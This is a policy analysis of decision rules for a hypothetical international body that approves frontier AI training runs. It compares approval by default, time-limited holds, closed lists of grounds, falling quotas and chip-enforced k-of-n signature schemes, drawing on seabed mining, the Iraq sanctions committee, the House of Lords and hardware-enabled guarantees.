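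A company or government agency needs a member state to sponsor it, and applies with a *plan of work* and an assessment of the likely environmental effects. The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts nominated by governments, reviews the plan. If the experts vote, a majority of those voting decides.

The plan then goes to a Council of 36 states. If the commission has recommended approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of four groups called chambers. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

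Three of the chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from land. The developing countries elected to the other seats form the fourth. If all 36 members vote, rejecting a plan takes at least 24 votes, including three of the four in each small chamber. Two of the four investor states can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. The investors come from the eight members that have spent the most on seabed mining, so they are likely to be sponsoring applicants.

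If the commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary rule. It first tries for consensus. If that fails, the plan needs the support of two thirds of those voting and must not be opposed by a majority in any chamber.

| | Commission recommends approval | Commission recommends refusal, or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | Approved | Not approved |
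| Smallest group that can secure approval | 2 members of one small chamber | 24 members |
| Smallest group that can prevent approval | 24 members | 3 members of one small chamber |

A narrow majority of the experts can therefore reverse the outcome. If 20 Council members opposed a plan and 16 supported it, the plan would go ahead if the experts had recommended it and fail if they had not.

The 1982 text was even more favorable to applicants. After an attempt at conciliation, a plan that the commission had recommended would have passed unless the Council, excluding the applicant's sponsors, agreed by consensus to reject it. The 1994 agreement replaced that consensus requirement with the two-thirds rule.

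According to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, one of which the contractor later gave up. No company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

### Nauru's two-year deadline

Mining also needs detailed regulations, which have a different voting rule. Under the convention, the Council adopts them by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can hold them up. The 1994 agreement sets a deadline meant to prevent this. If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan based on the convention's general principles.

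Nauru, a Pacific island state, used this clause in mid-2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. Members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve an application or only to consider one. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without regulations and set 2025 as the target for finishing them.

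It missed that target as well. After the July 2025 session, the text still had many bracketed passages that members hadn't agreed on, according to IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* (2025). The July 2026 session also ended without regulations, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium on mining (dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026)).

The deadline made the regulations more urgent but didn't produce them. Opponents of mining who had little hope of winning a two-thirds majority in every chamber could achieve much the same result by withholding agreement on the regulations. The United States had blocked the appointment of WTO judges in the same way.

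### The American route around the Authority

The Metals Company never tested the clause. In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, and the company's new American subsidiary applied for one within days. The United States has not ratified the convention and can attend the Authority's meetings only as an observer. It relies on a 1980 law that Congress passed as an interim measure while states were negotiating the convention, and argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

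American licensing has moved quickly since then. In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the program, allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company's subsidiary did so the next day and expanded the area it wants to mine from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometers, parts of which overlap areas that the company's other subsidiaries hold under contract with the Authority (The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026)). Alberts and Alegría calculated that, in the main mining zone of the Pacific, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining.

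In response, a draft Council decision asked the commission to investigate contractors that helped others mine outside the multilateral system, AFP reported in Terra Daily. The commission opened an inquiry into NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*. Both companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On July 18, 2026, the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested and to treat them fairly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026).

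NORI's 15-year exploration contract was about to expire. Under the 1994 agreement, the Council "shall" extend a contract for up to five years if the contractor has tried in good faith to prepare for mining but has been prevented by circumstances beyond its control. The commission had recommended the extension, and many members treated the inquiry as a separate matter (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The Council granted the extension on July 20. Greenpeace (2026), which opposes seabed mining, objected that the tribunal had not ordered the Council to grant it. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that some Council members also criticized the extension because another subsidiary was pursuing the same areas under American law.

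An obligation to approve protects an applicant from members who want something unrelated in return for their votes. It also left the Council with little leverage over a contractor whose parent company asked the United States for permission to mine while keeping its exclusive rights under the Authority.

The American process has not yet produced a mining permit. NOAA has certified one of the subsidiary's exploration applications, which means it found the company qualified, and conservation groups sued over the certification on September 30 (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). NOAA's decision on certifying the combined application slipped from the end of October to mid-December 2026, and an environmental review would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the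 Fast Track* (2026). A NOAA official told an industry conference that the agency would issue its first commercial permit within 12 months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a blog post that favors the industry.

In the bargaining model's terms, the American license improved the company's outside option, and the company began using it as soon as the US government made it available. If a major AI power stayed out of a body that authorizes AI projects, a company whose application was stuck could do the same by setting up a subsidiary in that country and applying there.

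### Who writes the recommendation

If a frontier AI project went ahead unless members voted it down, governments would compete to influence the staff who assess it. They would try to place their nationals on the staff and shape the tests applicants must pass. The same concern has already come up in seabed mining, where some of the commission's members have worked for organizations that hold exploration contracts.

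An independent staff of experts would not give a rival blocking power it could trade for concessions. If the staff refuse an American project because its safeguards are poor, they will refuse it whether or not China objects, so China can't offer to lift the refusal in exchange for anything. China's chance of stopping a project the staff approve is still only about 1 percent under a five-of-seven rule. China would gain leverage if it could influence the staff enough to have projects refused, but the staff would then no longer be independent.

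A staff that China trusted could still reduce the danger of sabotage by setting conditions that make a run less harmful to China. In the bargaining model at s = 0.5, an attack makes sense for the rival only if the run would harm it by more than 40, so conditions that cut the harm from 60 to below 40 would remove the threat without any veto. This might work for fears of accidents, but it would do much less about the fear of American dominance.

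Approval by default is also hard to defend when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose wrongly refusing a safe project does 10 units of harm through delay, and wrongly approving a dangerous one does 1,000. Approval by default then does less harm on average only if fewer than about one in a hundred of the projects the council fails to decide on are dangerous. The real figures are unknown, and projects that governments can't agree on may well be riskier than most.

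Seabed mining is a warning against approving applications by default. The metal-rich nodules that companies want to collect take millions of years to form, yet a plan to mine them could be approved because the Council ran out of time. Governments made approval automatic in the 1994 agreement to win over industrialized countries that had refused to ratify the convention, not because damage was easy to repair. The United States stayed out anyway.

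Defenders of approval by default can answer that refusal isn't safe either, because an applicant who expects endless obstruction may build outside the body's oversight, without the conditions its staff would have imposed. This argument is stronger for small and medium-sized training runs, where a mistake does limited damage and a backlog would be expensive. For the largest runs, refusal by default seems the better choice.

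Stop orders call for a different default from approvals. If the staff pause a run because of a dangerous test result, the pause could stand until the members vote to lift it, since an unnecessary pause can be reversed. Under the emergency rule in MIRI's agreement, by contrast, a tighter threshold lapses after 30 days unless both states approve it. A split vote on an EU crop approval instead passes the decision to the Commission.

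### The example council with approval by default

Suppose the council's staff have approved the American project, and their approval stands unless five of the seven members object. Only China and Russia object, so the application passes. India's abstention has the same effect as a vote in favor. Even if India and Japan also objected, there would be only four objections. The United States can protect its project as long as any two other members don't object.

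If the staff had refused to recommend the project, and approval had then needed five yes votes, the project would have fallen one vote short. The members' positions and the quota are the same in both cases.

The rule would protect a Chinese project just as well. If the staff approved one and the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain all objected, they would need India's support to block it. An American government that wanted this protection for its own projects might reject the rule for this reason, unless it was confident that the staff would never recommend a Chinese project it feared.

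## Limits on how long, and on what grounds, a member may block

Consensus lets any member block a project permanently, while approval by default leaves a rival with almost no blocking power. Founders who wanted something in between could let a member block a project only for a limited time or only for certain reasons.

A member with an unlimited hold can use delay as leverage. It can object without giving a reason, wait while the applicant pays for idle chips and falls behind competitors, and later offer to withdraw the objection in return for something unrelated, such as a tariff cut. It never has to defend a refusal, because officially it is still considering the application.

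### The committee that approved Iraq's imports

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, UN Security Council Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with Iraq and created the 661 Committee, made up of the Council's 15 members, to run the sanctions. From late 1996, the oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the money on civilian goods, but the committee had to approve the purchases.

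The committee that reviewed contracts under the UN Oil-for-Food Programme worked by consensus. A contract passed unless a member objected within two days for food and medicine, or seven days for other goods, according to *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), a report by Paul Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee. A member could block a contract outright or place a hold on it while reviewing the papers or waiting for information, with no deadline for lifting the hold.

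The value of contracts on hold grew quickly. A British minister told the UK Parliament (2000) that it was about $2.2 billion in November 2000, and by May 2001 it was some $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The highest figure on record is from late June 2002, when 2,202 applications worth over $5.4 billion were on hold, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003).

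The United States placed about 90 percent of the holds and Britain about 10 percent, and many members never placed any. The two countries also did most of the checking. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 60 American officials examined proposed sales of goods that might help Iraq's military. France's former ambassador to the UN wrote that only the United States and Britain received the complete contracts, because they had asked for them.

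### The case for the holds and the case against

The United States said it mainly wanted to keep out *dual-use* goods, meaning civilian goods with a possible military use. Iraq had a history of building banned weapons and misleading inspectors, and UN weapons inspectors had been out of the country since December 1998. Some of the contracts on hold in 2002 gave reasonable grounds for concern. One, for oil well equipment worth $9.2 million, included detonators and explosive charges. Another, for water trucks worth $34 million, was on hold because the supplier had not yet stated what the trucks consisted of and how much weight they could bear.

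British ministers said that their holds were mostly temporary and that suppliers often left out basic information. They also pointed out that Iraq's own bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of goods the committee had already approved. Many of the goods could not have arrived soon even if nobody had objected, because the program was short of money. Sevan (2002), in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan, Executive Director of the Iraq Programme*, told the Security Council that lifting every hold would have left the program $6.9 billion short.

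Iraq's *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* accused the two countries of placing holds "on the flimsiest of grounds and pretexts". Iraq had an interest in saying so, but UN officials and other governments also complained. Joy Gordon, an ethicist at Loyola University Chicago, wrote in MERIP, a publication on the Middle East, that holds kept goods for water treatment, electricity and food production out of Iraq for months or years. By her account, the United States kept blocking some goods after weapons inspectors had found that they posed no security risk.

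Sevan's figures on unanswered files are probably the most damaging evidence. In February 2002, suppliers of 616 contracts worth $1.86 billion had sent the information requested more than 60 days earlier, and the members behind the holds had not responded. Five weeks before, there had been 377 such contracts. A government that asks a question and ignores the answer is not waiting for information, though it may just have too many files to read. Sevan added that goods on hold, such as computers, were on sale in Baghdad shops. (The Volcker inquiry later reported evidence of corruption involving Sevan, which he denied, but his total for the holds is close to those of GAO and the committee.)

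Officials from other governments disagreed about the motives for the holds. A Dutch official told the inquiry that the United States was using them to bring about regime change, while a Portuguese official thought they were restrictive but not arbitrary. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, which could mean that the holds were unnecessary or that the sanctions had worked. An AI body would have the same difficulty, since no one can observe whether a project that never ran would have been dangerous.

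Members' freedom to object on any ground also did little to stop corruption in the program. Iraq was collecting kickbacks from suppliers, who covered the cost by raising their prices. UN staff reported suspiciously expensive contracts to the committee, but its members apparently put only one on hold because of its price.

### Trading holds for support

Several times, when it needed votes or goodwill, the United States released contracts it had put on hold. In March 2000, while the Security Council was reviewing conditions in Iraq, the United States lifted holds on more than $100 million of goods. The Los Angeles Times' *Under Pressure, U.S. Agrees to Lift Some Curbs on Iraq* reported that Washington hoped to strengthen support for keeping the sanctions. In June 2001, the United States released 410 contracts worth $703.5 million, according to UN News' *Iraq* (2001).

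China's contracts are the clearest example. In June 2001, the United States was negotiating a new list of controlled goods with the other permanent members and needed China not to veto it. On June 28, it lifted holds on nine Chinese contracts worth nearly $60 million, according to a press report reposted by the Global Policy Forum. Hamre (2001) circulated a Washington Post article that put the total released that month at more than $80 million and linked the releases to China's support. An American official denied a quid pro quo. When the Council adopted the list in May 2002, diplomats said the vote could free more than $700 million of Russian goods, according to PBS (2002).

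The timing doesn't prove a trade, since reviews sometimes finish at convenient moments. But if there was a trade, the United States used purchases by Iraq to bargain with China. A member of an AI body could similarly put a Japanese project on hold to get something from the United States, Japan's ally. Limiting what a rival may demand from the applicant would not prevent this.

### What the reforms changed

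In December 1999, the Security Council created a fast track for goods such as food and medicine. UN staff could approve a contract without the committee if every item in it was on an agreed "green list". The value of goods on hold kept rising, partly because the Council also removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales that year, which brought in many more contracts. Members could also still put anything not on the lists on hold.

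Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted unanimously in May 2002 (United Nations (2002)), made approval the default. Members drew up a Goods Review List of items with a possible military use, and only those items went to the committee. UN staff would approve everything else once technical experts had checked that it contained nothing on the list. Members could also object to a single item, whereas earlier one doubtful item had held up the whole contract.

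The experts came from the UN's weapons inspection commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they reassessed the old holds as well. The first batch, 14 contracts worth $7.62 million, went through in July, according to UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002). By the end of the year, the experts had reviewed 1,860 contracts:

| Result by December 31, 2002 | Contracts |
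|---|---|
| Nothing on the list, so approved | 969 |
| Experts still had questions | 753 |
| Experts found listed items | 119 |

The approved contracts made up 52 percent of the contracts reviewed but 34 percent of their value. About half of the holds the experts reviewed had therefore stopped goods that the committee's members did not think worth controlling once they had to agree on a list. Some suppliers may have provided missing details in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that all of those holds were baseless when members placed them. The review also left out contracts that the UN had already identified as containing dual-use goods. Those contracts went back to the suppliers' governments.

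The 753 contracts awaiting answers were worth almost $2.6 billion. An expert's question can stop a contract as long as a member's hold can, although an expert has less reason to ask for something in return. The March 2003 invasion ended the experiment before anyone could see whether the backlog would clear.

Gordon (2024) argues that the sanctions did so much damage largely because they worked through obscure bureaucratic procedures, including the holds and the consensus rule. Each of the following limits would have made some of this obstruction harder.

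### Time limits

If a hold expired after six months, a member could no longer delay a decision indefinitely, and the applicant would know the latest date for one. But a time limit isn't enough; a member of the Security Council's al-Qaida sanctions committee can hold a proposal for six months and then extend the hold by three.

In 2016, India proposed adding Masood Azhar, the Pakistani founder of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, to the sanctions list. China placed a hold, extended it, and rejected the proposal when the hold expired. The United States, with British and French support, tried again in 2017, and China did the same. China placed a hold on a new proposal in March 2019 and dropped its objection that May. Because the committee still needed consensus after a hold expired, the limit only gave China a date by which it had to object formally. To keep one member from blocking indefinitely,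 a time limit therefore needs to be followed by a vote or automatic approval.

Members could also take turns placing holds. If Russia placed its own six-month hold when China's ended, the applicant would wait a year. A rule that all holds run at the same time would prevent this. Members might stop the clock by asking questions. Iraqi ministers complained that members of the 661 Committee did this. But if the clock never stopped, an applicant could withhold information about a dangerous feature until time ran out. A reasonable compromise is to let only the body's staff stop the clock, and only while the applicant owes them information.

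### A closed list of grounds

A treaty could allow holds only for listed reasons, such as undeclared chips, a missing safety test or poor protection against theft of the finished model. A member could then no longer openly block a project over a trade dispute.

A member blocking over a trade dispute could still give a listed reason and bargain privately over the dispute. This is easier when the listed reasons are broadly worded. An American official conceded to the Volcker inquiry that the United States understood dual use more broadly than other members of the Iraq sanctions committee did. The United States repeatedly blocked atropine, a drug used in surgery under general anesthesia, because Iraqi soldiers might also inject it as an antidote to nerve gas. Gordon objected to including the drug on the list of goods subject to review because the list made an extreme American position look like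 the Security Council's own.

Members will also fight over what goes on the list. Wagner (2002), in *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, reported that the United States had worked on reforming the Iraq sanctions for more than a year. The hardest part was getting the United States and Russia to agree on a set of dual-use items in nine categories, including computers and telecommunications.

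An AI body's members would disagree most about whether fear of another member's dominance is a valid ground for blocking. Accepting it would let China put any powerful American project on hold, but rejecting it would leave China with no legitimate way to raise the concern most likely to make it consider sabotage.

### Review by experts

A closed list of permitted grounds changes little if the member that placed a hold also decides whether its stated ground is true. Experts could instead make that decision and lift a hold if they found no evidence for its ground, which would end many holds placed on a pretext.

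Expert review limits a member's power to block only if the experts' opinion is binding. A 1996 resolution gave UN weapons inspectors a role in judging dual-use exports to Iraq, but the United States could still refuse contracts the inspectors considered safe. Only after the 2002 reform could a contract cleared by the experts go ahead without the sanctions committee's approval.

A government can get around expert review by saying that its evidence is secret. If Chinese spies learned that an American developer had lied about its safety tests, China might rather lose the argument than reveal how it knew. Letting a few experts see secret evidence in confidence might help, but only if governments trusted them not to leak it. Experts may also need access to the model, and the applicant could deny access to protect its trade secrets. In that case the hold should probably stand, since otherwise the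 applicant would gain by refusing.

### A quota that falls with time

Under Intelsat's interim agreements, some decisions needed fewer extra votes after 60 days. An AI body could lower its quota over time in the same way. The example council, with equal votes, could require six of seven votes at first, five after three months and four after six months.

China and Russia can stop the American project under the first quota. If the European Union, Japan, Britain and India each withhold their vote 15 percent of the time, as in the earlier estimates, and nobody changes position, the outcomes are:

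| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Passes after three months | 52% |
| Passes after six months | 37% |
| Never passes | 11% |

Letting members block a project only for a limited time gives a rival time to negotiate but prevents a small minority from blocking the project forever. A project that most members oppose still fails.

A falling quota weakens the minority's bargaining position because everyone knows when the minority will lose its blocking power. In the vote-buying model of Groseclose and Snyder, reducing the quota from six to four cut the applicant's payments from 210 to 105. An applicant that could wait six months for the lower quota would do so to pay less. Opponents could demand changes to the application and then argue that the changed version has to start again at the higher quota. The treaty should therefore specify which changes return an application to the higher quota.

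### A veto that only delays

The UK's House of Lords has had only a delaying veto over most bills since 1911. Until then, the unelected Lords could reject any bill from the elected House of Commons. After the Lords rejected the government's 1909 budget, the Parliament Act 1911 allowed bills on taxation and spending to become law without their consent after one month. Most other bills could become law without it if the Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to two sessions and one year.

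The Lords usually give way before the delay runs out, and governments have passed only seven acts without their consent. The delay still matters because it makes a government choose between accepting changes and waiting. An AI applicant under a delaying veto would face the same choice.

A delay can become a permanent block if circumstances change before it ends. The Commons passed home rule for Ireland three times from 1912 to 1914 over the Lords' opposition. It became law in September 1914, after the First World War had begun, but Parliament suspended it the same day and it never took effect. Under a two-year delay, the Lords could also kill many bills late in a parliament, because an election might come before the delay ended. A rival member could likewise delay an American AI project until a new president took office or a chip supplier's contract ran out.

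The majority can also abuse this kind of rule. The Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 act, which halved the Lords' delaying power, over the Lords' opposition. China would hardly accept a six-month hold that a majority could shorten to one month. The Commons can't use the 1911 act to extend a parliament's maximum term, and an AI treaty could similarly bar a majority from shortening the hold.

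### A duty to explain

In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto. The state that cast the veto can speak first but doesn't have to speak. Permanent members have kept using the veto. China and Russia blocked new sanctions on North Korea a month later, and the United States has since vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. The prospect of a debate may have prevented some vetoes, but there is no way to count them.

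Explaining a block probably matters more where secrecy is normal. The 661 Committee's rules allowed it to open its meetings to the public, but it never did. As criticism grew, other members pressed the United States to justify its holds, and the United States sometimes released goods afterward. Requiring members to explain blocks publicly would make it harder for a government to call a project unsafe while privately demanding lower tariffs.

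Governments can meet a duty to explain their blocks with a vague sentence about national security. Even a true explanation may not embarrass them. China, for example, could say openly that it fears American dominance, and much of the world might sympathize.

### What delay costs in AI

Delay has unusually serious consequences in AI because systems improve quickly. The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) and Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*) both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows 2.8-fold during a six-month hold and eightfold in a year. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so the current rate is uncertain.

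A lead can disappear just as fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues' estimate, described earlier, was about six months. At the doubling rate above, a seven-month lead means the leader's systems can handle tasks more than three times as long as its rival's can.

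If China kept advancing during a six-month hold while the American developer stood still, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the developer could still improve its methods and train models below the body's threshold, and China would also need approval for its own largest runs. The founders could suspend a member's own applications while its hold on someone else's project lasted, so that blocking would delay its own projects too.

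An applicant can reduce the harm from a hold by applying early. If it files six months before its data center is ready, a six-month hold does it little harm and gives the rival little to bargain with. But a developer may not know that far ahead what it wants to train, and an early application gives the rival more time to prepare an attack.

### How long a hold a rival needs

In the bargaining model, these delays can amount to blocking power. Suppose a run is worth 100 to the applicant and loses 5 for each month of delay, so it is worth nothing after 20 months. The hold then gives the rival leverage because the applicant will pay to avoid the delay.

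At s = 0.5, where sabotage would succeed half the time, both sides accept concessions worth between 10 and 60. If the rival can extract everything the applicant would lose from the delay, a hold of 2 to 12 months produces those concessions. If the two sides evenly split the saving from avoiding the delay, the hold must be twice as long, 4 to 24 months. In practice it must be shorter than 20 months, because a 20-month hold makes the run worthless and so amounts to a full veto, which the applicant refuses at s = 0.5.

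| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival extracts the full cost of delay | 2 to 12 months | About 7 months or more |
| Even split | 4 to just under 20 months | About 14 months or more |

A six-month limit works at s = 0.5 under either assumption but is too short at s = 0.9, where the rival's threat is stronger.

Unlike the effect of a quota, the length of a hold doesn't depend on how the members in the middle vote. Founders would still have to guess how much harm a month of delay will do, which varies with the pace of AI progress and the size of the applicant's lead.

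These figures assume that the rival gains nothing from the delay itself. If China gained more than 5 from each month of delay because it was catching up, waiting would be worth more to it than any concession the applicant would accept, so it would use the whole hold every time.

### The example council with a six-month hold

Suppose any member of the example council can place a six-month hold, after which the council decides by weighted vote with a quota of 67. China places a hold on the American project. When the hold expires, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain cast their 70 votes in favor, and the project passes six months late.

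In the model, the United States loses 30 from the delay. It would therefore make concessions worth up to 30 to have the hold lifted early, or 15 with an even split, perhaps by sharing test results or letting Chinese inspectors check the safeguards. Either amount is enough for China at s = 0.5. If Russia could add a second hold after China's, the United States would lose 60, the most it would tolerate.

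China could also spend the six months lobbying the project's other supporters, since the project has only three votes to spare.

A Chinese project would fare worse under the same rule. The United States could hold it for six months and then defeat it in the vote with its own 40 votes, so the American veto would be permanent while China's would be temporary. Lowering the quota to 60 would make the American veto temporary too, but China would then need all five other members to vote for its project.

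## Votes that AI chips and split keys enforce

Under every voting rule so far, the losers can ignore the result. Britain went on licensing boats around South Georgia after Russia blocked the catch limit, and a state with its own data center could train a model that an authorizing body had refused. Aarne and Petrie worked out how AI chips could prevent this. The chips would run only computations that a set of rules allows, and would accept new rules only if enough states had signed them cryptographically.

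### How new rules reach a chip

The design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can block computations that break the rules in its firmware (the software built into a device). One rule might stop any training run above 10^25 operations unless the model has passed certain safety tests. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a mechanism wipes the secret keys inside and could also make the chip permanently useless.

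A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives the signature check in enough detail to program it. Together, the two reports suggest this procedure:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer loads the guarantee processor with a public key for each state that may sign. The state keeps the matching private key. Only the private key can make a signature, but anyone can check one with the public key.
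2. Members negotiate new rules, and engineers write them as a firmware update.
3. Each state that agrees signs a *hash* of the update, which is a short string computed from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so nobody can collect signatures for one set of rules and install another.
4. The chip's owner loads the update and the signatures. The guarantee processor computes the hash itself, discards signatures from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, checks the rest and counts them. If there are enough, it installs the update.
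5. Each update has a lifetime, perhaps three months, which an onboard clock tracks. When it runs out, the chip stops working, or falls back on a more restrictive set of rules, until the owner installs a valid update.

Without the last step, an owner who preferred the old rules could keep them by never installing the new ones. A remote stop order wouldn't solve this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order. Withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

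The lifetime also determines how fast a new rule takes effect. With three-month lifetimes, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter lifetimes mean more work for operators, but chips don't need an internet connection because the files can be delivered by any route. If a chip measures its lifetime by counting its own operations instead of using a clock, an owner could leave it idle and use the remaining operations later under the old rules.

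A set of governments could use the same method to approve a single training run. Chips could require a license for that run, signed by all or a majority of the governments. The double approval by inspectors in MIRI's two-power agreement could become two signatures on such a license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes time-limited licenses as a pause button, because governments could stop development by declining to renew them.

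### A missing signature counts as a no

Aarne and Petrie use "consensus" to mean that every state in a set must sign an update. This rule is closer to unanimity, because a state can block an update just by not signing. China could not let an American project through by staying silent, as it could under consensus, and its signature would be lasting proof that it had approved.

Approval by default is also hard to build into chips. A chip can't distinguish an application that nobody opposed from one whose owner discarded the objections. A body that wanted approval by default, or holds that expire, would need a trusted office to sign the license once the deadline passed without enough objections. That office could then block projects by refusing to sign.

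### A fixed set of approvers or k of n votes

In the simpler of the two systems that Aarne and Petrie compare, a small fixed set of *approvers*, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every update. This makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But the rules can address a danger only if the least worried approver agrees, and a larger set is likely to include a less worried one. Small states could act together as a single approver, which would give them a reason to join.

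Members could instead share n votes, with k required to approve an update. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might negotiate votes of its own. The published check counts each signer once, but a state with 40 votes could hold 40 keys.

As in any weighted vote, a state with v votes can block alone if the others can't reach k without it, that is, if

v > n − k.

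If there are 100 votes (n) and 67 are required (k), then n − k is 33. If a state with 33 votes refuses to sign, the others still have the 67 they need. A state with 34 votes leaves them only 66, so it can block. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least" n − k votes to block, which is one too few. If every vote were required, their version would let a state with no votes block.

They argue that a major state without a blocking share would be vulnerable, because a large enough majority could slow down the type of chip that state mainly uses, or force a leader in AI to share its technology. They therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block, which would make each one an approver in practice. But they add that some states may want a supermajority to be able to restrain a country that has become too powerful, and might accept the risk of being restrained themselves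 if they didn't know which country that would be.

A quota of 67 allows at most two states to hold blocking shares. If the United States and China had 34 votes each, their combined 68 votes could pass anything, and the other members' 32 votes would never change a result. The outcome would be much like MIRI's council of two. With a quota of 80, three states could each hold a blocking share of 21 votes, and the remaining members would share 37 votes, enough to block if they acted together.

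### Letting the rules run out

In most organizations, when a state blocks a new rule, the old one stays in force. When chips enforce the votes, the old rule expires too, and every chip under the agreement stops working. One approver could shut down much of the world's AI industry by refusing to sign anything, and could demand large concessions in return for signing.

Aarne and Petrie's first remedy is to let fewer signatures extend the current rules than it takes to change them. If one signature is enough, no approver can cause a shutdown alone. But suppose all the approvers agree to tighten the rules, and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old ones for some of its data centers. The chips there have no way of detecting that new rules exist. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but makes a shutdown easier. With three approvers, the numbers are:

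| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Approvers needed to force a shutdown | Approvers needed to keep old rules alive secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of approvers, so no setting makes both abuses hard in a small group.

Two technical measures could reduce the second problem. Chips could prove to other states which version of the rules they are running, although a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them in a secret data center. Or each state's private key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so the state couldn't sign both a replacement and an extension for the same period. The details still need research.

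Another remedy is a *baseline ruleset*, a fallback that always allows ordinary uses of the chip. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It might permit clusters that are too small to be dangerous and have little bandwidth to the outside. It might also permit specific tasks that the signatories have approved in advance, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A state could then halt frontier development by not signing, without stopping a hospital from using its diagnostic software.

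The baseline has to be right the first time, because nobody can force owners to update it. A baseline that is too generous allows dangerous uses, and one that is too strict leaves the threat of a shutdown almost as powerful as before. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very difficult to include in early versions.

The founders could avoid shutdowns by dropping forced updates. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them new permissions, so approvers could block new permissions but never withdraw old ones. This design might suit a regime that starts out very strict after a serious incident. But nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw, and better algorithms would gradually make small, permitted training runs more dangerous.

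### The case for the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider whether the power to stop everything might be desirable. AI development could endanger people everywhere, so arguably it should proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Their version puts separate rules on chips for AI research and development. If an approver let those rules expire, research would stop, while chips running existing models would continue under a baseline. These uses may be hard to separate, since developers use existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

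A veto built into chips would also outlast the threat of sabotage that justified it. In the bargaining model, a rival may attack early because it expects its ability to sabotage the project to fade. If the chips can't run without the rival's signature, it keeps its leverage and has less reason to attack early.

Applicants' main objection would be that locked chips take away their option to walk away. At s = 0.5, an applicant that still has this option refuses to accept a full veto. Once it has filled its data centers with locked chips, walking away is worth nothing, so it has to accept the veto. A sensible government would work this out before buying the chips, but it might still agree if the same chips gave it a veto over its rival's projects.

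### When one member has broken its chips

A state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones again, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react. A secret break is more dangerous. Suppose engineers in one state find a flaw that lets them unlock their own chips. When the other states find out and write a repair, the repair needs that state's signature.

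The state that broke the rules can refuse to sign, leaving the honest states bound by rules that no longer bind it. If it can also block an extension of the rules, the honest states' chips stop working. Letting a majority extend the rules would prevent the shutdown but keep their flaws in place. Aarne and Petrie write that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make the arrangement unacceptable to key states.

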